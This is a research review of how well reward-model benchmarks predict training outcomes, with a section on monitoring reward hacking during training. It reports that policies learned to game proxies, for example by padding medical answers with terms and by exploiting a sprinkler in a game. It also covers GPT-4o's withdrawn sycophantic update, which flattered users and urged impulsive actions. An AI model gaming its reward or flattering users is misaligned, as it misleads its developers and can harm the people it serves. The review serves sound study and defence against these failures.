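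Scores on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons hardly predicted this outcome, with an r² (the square of the correlation) of 0.03 for one policy. The right answers in those comparisons were human-written solutions averaging 219 tokens (word fragments), while the wrong ones came from a version of GPT-4 that tended to write longer solutions. A reward model could therefore score well or badly because it favoured shorter or longer answers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took each wrong answer from a randomly chosen model, which raised r² to 0.82.

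Using three wrong answers from different models raised it further, to 0.92. Three restyled versions of a single wrong answer gave only 0.21, so the variety of the answers mattered more than their number. A test that predicts overoptimisation well is not always the best predictor of how the trained policy performs. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with overoptimisation but 0.74 with results after PPO, where the best design exceeded 0.83. With 16 designs compared on only 14 reward models, the best designs may have scored highest partly by chance.

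*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 requests, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. About 70% of the requests are from real users and were previously unused, so it is less likely that a reward model was trained on them.

The researchers tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The actual interval should be wider because many of the models share a base model or training data, but the correlation is still strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results.

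The results differed when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60. Benchmark scores could be used to identify some poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones.

Other reward models scored well on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy at all. The researchers attribute this mainly to lineage, the series of models from which a reward model or policy was built. Reward models built from Tulu worked well, while those built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so sharing a base model was not enough. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than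 the policy.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than download the reward model itself. Their PPO results may look somewhat better than they should, because they report the best checkpoint from each training run. A reward model that first improved the policy and then damaged it would still get a good result.

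### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy would predict the results of optimisation well if reward models made only random errors. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Let A be the accuracy on random pairs of answers and s the share of any gain in reward that is a real gain in quality. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, and it simplifies to

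s = cos²(π(1 − A))

An accuracy of 90% corresponds to an s of 0.90, 75% to 0.50 and 60% to 0.10. Under this model, reward models with the same accuracy are equally good. Wen and colleagues found that some of their real reward models did not follow the curve, presumably because their errors were systematic. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers repeatedly makes the same mistake, which a policy can learn to exploit.

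Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences in reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a simple model of training that shows why size matters. A policy gives each possible answer a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. If the answers share no features, training changes the logit of an answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

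Here π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's current average reward. Training increases the policy's preference for answers with above-average reward, and preferences change fastest for answers that are already common.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training progresses very slowly when reward variance is low, meaning that a policy's answers to the same request get similar rewards, because the training landscape is then almost flat. For example, suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the good answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.25. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, it rises at 0.005, which is 50 times slower, even though ranking accuracy is 100% in both cases.

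The variance of the rewards depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model may work for one policy and not for another. A reward model can separate other models' answers well but give nearly the same score to everything this policy writes, and multiplying all the rewards by 50 doesn't fix that. A developer can easily check the variance by sampling several answers to each request from the policy and calculating how much their rewards vary. High variance is not enough by itself, since random scores also vary.

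### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues use the same formula to work out which errors matter. An error on an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. An error also does little damage if the answer's reward is below the policy's average, because training will generally make the answer less likely no matter how far below average its reward is. The exception is when the answer was the best one available.

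If a reward model overrates a bad answer so much that it gets the highest reward, the policy may learn to give that answer. Even a middling reward can slow training if the bad answer is common, because the policy may keep giving it for a long time before finding a better one.

More surprisingly, a reward model can train a better policy by underrating a decent answer. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent answer (0.8) 20% of the time, and many different poor answers (−1 each) the other 79%. Its average true reward is −0.62.

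| | Accurate rewards | Decent answer wrongly given −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's average reward | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Rate of change for the best answer's logit | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Rate of change for the decent answer's logit | 0.284 | −0.004 |

With accurate rewards, the decent answer's logit initially grows more than 17 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy concentrates on the decent answer, the best one becomes even rarer, and learning stalls. When the rewards contain the error, the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

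Shang and colleagues prove that accurate rewards can delay a model from learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time if it gives that answer rarely enough at the start. The proof covers a single request, answers unrelated to one another, and exactly calculated updates. In practice, a decent answer often resembles the best one, in which case learning the decent answer may not delay learning the best.

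An experiment on a language model suggests that the effect also occurs in practice. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B requests with two added instructions, such as to start the response with a verb. The model sometimes learned only the easier instruction when it earned half a point for each one it followed, but it could learn both when it earned a point only for following both. Both reward schemes tended to work if the model was about equally likely to follow each instruction at the start of training.

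### Harm-aware accuracy and regret

Shang and colleagues turned this analysis into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It excuses a ranking error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward for that request, V̄, which an evaluator estimates by sampling the policy's answers. A reward model passes a comparison if

the highest r among the rejected answers < max(r(y⁺), V̄)

Suppose V̄ is 0.5 for each of these four requests:

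| Reward of preferred answer | Highest reward of a rejected answer | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Fail | Fail |

Ranking accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. In the third comparison, training would make both answers less likely, so their order hardly matters. In the last comparison, training would make the worse answer more likely.

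Harm-aware accuracy can overrate a reward model. If the preferred answer in the third comparison were the best one the policy could give, training would suppress it, yet the reward model would still pass. A reward model that gave 1 to everything the policy wrote and 0 to every answer in the test set would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, although the policy could learn nothing from it. An evaluator should therefore also check the reward variance.

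To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They chose reward models with widely differing scores on RewardBench 2. The reference outcome was the increase in score from ArmoRM, a separate reward model not used in the training.

They also calculated the regret from choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy:

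regret = 100 × (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best

R_best is the largest improvement that any of the reward models produced, and R_chosen is the improvement from the chosen one. If the best reward model raises quality by 0.40 and the chosen one by 0.30, the regret is 25%.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with improvement and a lower regret than ranking accuracy. But the Spearman correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and in some settings it was negative. Giving less weight to comparisons with improbable answers did not consistently help. The pattern was similar with a different gold reward model and with a GPT model as the judge, so it probably doesn't depend on the particular way ArmoRM scores answers.

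Regret is often more useful to a developer than correlation. If ten reward models improve a policy by between 5.0 and 5.2 points, a benchmark that orders them at random has a correlation of about zero, but the regret can't exceed 4%. The decent Tulu-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment were in roughly this position. Regret is high, however, when a benchmark orders most reward models correctly but puts a very bad one at the top.

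### Stronger correlations from other measures

Some newer studies report much better predictions than Shang and colleagues found. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Such a model may choose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, the model chooses the reply that responds kindly to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because that reply uses bullet points.

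The researchers' fidelity score is the share of comparisons in which a reward model makes the right choice and gives reasons that match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations, in part from human reviews, and judged whether the reasons matched. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. When the researchers trained a policy with each reward model, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

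Across the reward models used for training, fidelity on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average results, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity, and 0.382 and 0.220 for accuracy.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, one of only seven reward models. For the other six, the published results give a correlation on HelpSteer3 of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for plain accuracy, so fidelity is only slightly ahead. It would still be wrong to dismiss RRM-32B as an outlier, because a developer would want to foresee its collapse and accuracy did not predict it. But one case can't show how reliably a low fidelity score predicts a collapse.

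Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure how well a reward model's preferences survive changes that shouldn't affect them. They make ten kinds of change, such as adding typing errors to the request, or replacing words in the answers with synonyms or translating them. For each pair of answers, the reward model's confidence in the better one is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

where y⁻ is the rejected answer. The effect size of a change is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of that loss. If the losses average 0.03 and have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.3.

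The researchers then used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one with ordinary requests and answers and one with altered ones. GPT-5 compared the two policies, instructed to ignore style, format and language. The reward models' risk scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.881 with how often the policy from the altered setting won. A negative correlation is expected, since a higher risk score should mean a worse policy.

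Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger than it would be among typical reward models, for the same reason that a narrow range makes it look weaker. The outcome is also unusual in that it measures how much worse a policy performs when the training conditions are messy. A reward model that produces equally poor policies whether or not the conditions are messy would therefore look fine.

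*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each request, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the user's known preferences (the preferred answer) and one that avoided them (the rejected answer). Human annotators gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those preferences and the rejected answers about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

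The researchers report that their benchmark predicts the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences. However, they judged the resulting answers by the same lists of user preferences they had used to build the benchmark's comparisons. That suits a developer who wants personalised answers, but it gives the new benchmark an advantage over benchmarks based on a different account of what users want.

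### How far the results conflict

The correlations come from very different tests:

| Study | Reward models | Reference outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Human votes after DPO | Pearson 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Gold reward | Spearman 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Performance on maths problems after PPO | r² above 0.83 for the best design, or a correlation of about 0.91 |
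| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Task results, best-of-16 | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Task results after PPO | Low, with little difference among decent reward models |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with four policies | Gold reward after reinforcement learning | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Task results after reinforcement learning | Pearson 0.95 for fidelity, 0.37 for accuracy |
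| Zang and colleagues | 10 | Win rate of the policy from the altered setting | Spearman 0.88 after reversing the sign |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the high figures from Lai and colleagues and from Zang and colleagues are for new measures, not for ranking accuracy. Lai, Malik and Shang and their colleagues all found weak correlations between ranking accuracy and results after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N results are easier to predict, and the evidence for that comes from the largest sample.

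Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO is higher, but their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, and all shared the policy's base model. Their experiment therefore removed the differences in lineage that undermined Malik and colleagues' predictions. Shang and colleagues mixed reward models of different origins, as a developer browsing public reward models would. The benchmark scores of these models varied widely, so a narrow range can't explain the weak correlations.

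Kim and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others, because they also used public reward models of different kinds, yet found test designs that predicted PPO results well. Mathematics may be an easier case, since an answer is either right or wrong and the test can use the same kind of problem as the training. Their best designs also used varied wrong answers, which may be why those designs did better than ordinary benchmarks. It is unclear whether similar designs would work for advice or creative writing.

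Chance could account for much of the rest. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.78, which includes the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found with nine. With seven reward models, the interval around 0.947 runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, so fidelity probably predicts something in that experiment. But the researchers who proposed fidelity, the risk score and harm-aware accuracy each tested their own measure on reward models they chose. Settling which is best would require calculating all three measures for the same reward models and training several policies on each reward model.

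Until someone does that, a developer can use benchmark accuracy to eliminate poor reward models but shouldn't rely on it to choose among the good ones. It would be safer to measure the reward variance of four or five candidates on the policy's answers, preferably after retraining them from the developer's own base model. A short training run on each would then show which one improves that policy most. If resources allow, one of the runs should use the least accurate candidate on the shortlist, because otherwise the developer would not notice if the benchmark ranked the candidates wrongly for this policy.

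## Repeating the check while the score is optimised

A score that ranks answers correctly before training can become misleading during training. A tracking test samples only the answers that the policy gives at the time of the test. Training then makes the policy give more of the answers that score highest, including some whose scores are too high.

Suppose a reward model ranks 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is confident nonsense. A test on 200 random answers has an 82% chance of containing no nonsense, and one such answer among the 200 would lower Spearman's rho only to about 0.97. If a developer shows users the highest-scoring of 16 answers, they will see nonsense 1.6% of the time. With the same reward model, that rises to 63% when the developer selects from 1,000 answers and 99% when selecting from 5,000.

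### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means behaviour that earns a high score but serves the designer's goal badly. A precise definition has to exclude scores that were never sensible proxies for that goal. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, for example, but nobody would call that score a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be.

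Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solve both problems by comparing the result with a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation:

- A score is a correlated proxy if it has a positive Pearson correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

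A score can pass a tracking test and still cause harm when it is later optimised. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate simulated traffic, and the true goal is to keep everyone's journeys short. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. But a policy that maximised average speed made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

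The same thing happened in four other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. In a simulator of diabetes patients, it prioritised saving money on insulin. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model used in place of a larger one. In a simple game, a robot earned extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all its tomatoes appeared to be watered.

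| True reward (higher is better) | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty works because the proxy's correlation with the true reward holds only for behaviour like the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

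true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the old ones. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. With an r of 0.95, a χ² of 4 would still guarantee a gain of 0.40. A better result on the tracking test therefore allows more optimisation, but still only a limited amount.

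The results in the last column use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A developer could find that strength only by measuring the true reward, so the penalty doesn't remove the need to measure the reference outcome.

Small changes to each action can also add up. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin looked much like the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Someone monitoring an AI agent should therefore check the situations it ends up in as well as its individual actions.

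### The overoptimisation curve of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimisation develops in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

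They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the optimised policy gives. Here π is the optimised policy and π₀ the starting one, so the divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

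The coefficient α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gain from best-of-N sampling peaks at d = α/(2β), and it is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and N is about 148. A developer who chose the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would then get worse answers, on average, than one who chose the highest-scoring of 148.

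Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

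Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping, in that the policy moved along the same curve but settled sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be carried over to the other.

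The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with human-written ones, and took these judgements as the reference outcome. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

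### Scaling with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws:

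1. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. The best of m random answers then beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log m).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than choosing the best of those answers, which makes the limit grow with √log M.
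3. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much its developer knows.
4. Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines the possible gain.

To test the formula, the researchers trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then found the highest gold reward each model reached with best-of-N sampling, for N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels contained noise. The data therefore support diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the exact formula.

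The returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log M. For best-of-N sampling, this means that doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling N. They have not tested this with human preferences or by training policies.

Their formula describes a ceiling and doesn't predict a fall once K exceeds log M. In the proof, the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further can stop helping but can't lower the expected true reward. Real reward models cause a fall because they depart from this ideal in particular ways.

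### Errors that produce no peak

Some errors in a score are harmless however much the score is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a score equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change how answers are ranked, so best-of-N sampling still picks the answer with the highest true reward, however large N is.

Random noise does not always produce a peak either. With the independent, normally distributed errors discussed earlier, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. The peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments must therefore have come from noise with a different distribution or from systematic errors, such as consistently scoring a certain kind of bad answer too highly.

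Wahi also cites an analysis of best-of-N sampling in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so a developer can't assume that early training is safe or that the true reward will peak.

Wahi suggests, as a working signal of overoptimisation, a score that rises between two checkpoints while an independent measure of the task falls. Both this signal and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition miss exploits that leave quality unchanged. In one case Wahi describes, a prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Nobody had changed the model's weights, so the check is also necessary when a team optimises only prompts.

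### A medical rubric that rewarded worse answers

Developers can also use a rubric as a reward. An AI judge decides which of the rubric's criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this reward can rise while the answers get worse.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics for 300 steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. They scored its answers to HealthBench, a set of health questions, in two ways. Rubric coverage uses criteria written for each question, much like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used to calculate the training reward, judged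 both.

| Training of the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the limit on answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| More weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

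Coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1, so a check of coverage alone would have shown only a gain. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

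#### Edits that revealed the problem before training

The reward's weakness was visible without any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in ways that imitated the trained model's habits, and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit | Ordinary reward | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
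| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size are probably noise. Under the ordinary reward, deleting the key advice lowered the score by no more than that, while naming an item raised it by 7.3 points. An answer that lost its most important sentence and gained a medical term would score about 6 points higher. This is the kind of two-sided test described earlier, and it takes far less compute than a training run.

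The incentive comes from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may earn the same reward, but the reminder is much easier to learn.

#### Length, judges and data

Long answers were part of the problem, but shortening them didn't solve it. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. They still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's answers, so the control doesn't show how the trained model would have done if its answers had stayed as short as they were before training.

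Changing the judge didn't reverse the result either. GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. It also ranked 11 versions of the model in a similar order to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84. When comparing answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

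In the scores from a third judge, which came from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. A company using a related judge as its reference would therefore have seen a large gain and a fairly small loss.

The KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty acts like early stopping. The training data did not cause the loss of appropriateness. Ordinary fine-tuning on published answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, with HealthBench coverage about as high as with the rewritten groups. However, the fine-tuned model did worse on a medical exam and a science test.

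No clinicians graded these answers. On a separate set that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

#### How far regrouping helps

In the grouped version, several criteria earn their combined weight only if the answer meets all of them. If a group carries weight w and the criteria are independent, raising the chance of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward at the rate

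w × (the product of the chances of meeting the group's other criteria)

When ten equally weighted criteria are scored separately, meeting each one adds 0.1 to the reward. If they are split into two groups of five, and a group counts only when all five are met, meeting one criterion adds an average of just 0.03 when the answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of the other four, but 0.41 when that chance is 95%. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for scattered mentions.

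Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. Having the judge read the same checklist as a whole and give one score recovered 38% of the loss. This is good evidence that how the criteria were combined caused part of the fall. The rewritten version was hardly any better in medicine, though it helped more in science.

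Most of the loss remained. The researchers attribute this to the group scores still being added together, which lets a policy make up for failing one group by satisfying another. That can't be the whole explanation, because putting all the criteria into a single group gave an appropriateness of only 36.9. It probably also matters that the rubric never penalises unrequested material. Adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness to 43.1 with the rewritten groups, although that criterion overlaps with what the physicians' criteria measure.

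In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so 62% of the drop occurred in the first sixth of the run.

The effect also depended on the subject. On a different set of quality criteria, ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Human judgments would be especially useful in science, where the two judges disagreed about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

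### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company saw possible risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

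The model had done well in offline evaluations, which test a model before release, and in A/B tests with users. Some expert testers felt that it was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testers' instructions were to focus on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to detect the behaviour and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

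The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment, which Willison (2025) quotes in *2nd May 2025*, was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer. If people like flattery, a reward based on ratings and the results of an A/B test based on users' reactions will both tend to rise with sycophancy, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model has improved. A better reference outcome would measure the harm directly, for example by testing whether the model objects when users describe dangerous plans. The test has to cover the combined update, since changes that are safe separately may not be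 safe together.

In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised broader evaluations and more opportunities for users to test models before release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a failure lasting a few days reached many people.

### A monitoring routine

The following routine is for a company training a policy on a reward model or rubric. The numbers are starting points.

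1. Measure the score and the reference outcome for the starting policy, and try cheap edits like those in the rubric study. Write down the stopping rules before training begins.

2. Place several checkpoints early. For a run of 300 steps, checks at steps 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300 would have caught the medical model's decline while most of the run was still ahead.

3. At each checkpoint, collect new answers to requests that are not in the training data. Measure the reference outcome on a random sample, and separately on some of the highest-scoring answers, since a score can agree with quality overall but not at the top.

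4. Compare the average reference outcome with its starting value. If about half of the answers pass, 300 answers per checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 1,200.

5. Recompute the correlation between score and reference outcome using only the latest answers. Mixing in older ones could hide a recent change.

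6. Apply the stopping rules, then confirm the chosen checkpoint on requests that played no part in choosing it. If six checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best-looking one will appear almost 4 points better than it is.

The average and the correlation can lead to different conclusions, so both are necessary. If every answer becomes longer and worse, the average falls, but the score may still rank the latest answers correctly. The correlation may also fall only because training has made the answers more alike.

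| Since the last check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Score up, reference outcome better | Continue |
| Score up, reference outcome unchanged | Pause and read the highest-scoring answers, looking for an exploit |
| Score up, reference outcome worse | Measure again with new answers, and stop if they confirm the fall |
| Reference outcome better, correlation much lower | Check whether the answers have become more alike; if not, collect new preference labels before continuing |
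| Reference outcome worse than before training | Confirm with new answers, then return to an earlier checkpoint, whatever the score |

Confirmation matters because each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm. Six independent checks at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. If the company stops only when a second sample also shows a significant fall, that chance drops to about 1.5%.

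Training against one monitor can weaken another that the developers held out of training. A held-out monitor therefore can't replace the reference outcome, and it needs the same checks during training.

The check has to continue after release, because users and their requests change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends setting thresholds from past data only if those data still resemble current conditions, and then testing them on data from a later period. It also warns that a stable distribution of scores does not show that a model is behaving correctly. Reviewers' decisions on alerts can help recalibrate a monitor.

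When a company reviews a sample of flagged and unflagged cases, it has to weight the results by the size of the group each sample came from. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers find harm in 50 of 100 flagged conversations and 4 of 400 unflagged ones. Adding up the reviewed cases suggests that the monitor catches 50 of 54 harmful conversations, or 93%. But scaled up to all the conversations, the samples imply about 500 harmful conversations among the flagged and 990 among the unflagged, so the monitor catches only about a third. Because the unflagged estimate is based on only four harmful cases, the share caught could be anywhere from about 17% to 65%, even before counting uncertainty in the flagged sample. Reviewing more unflagged conversations would narrow that range most.

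There is little evidence about how well such monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring method or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production and 45 reported no formal evaluation. A company should therefore test its own routine. It could train a small policy on a reward with a known flaw, such as extra points for naming medical terms, and see whether the stopping rules end the run before the answers get much worse.
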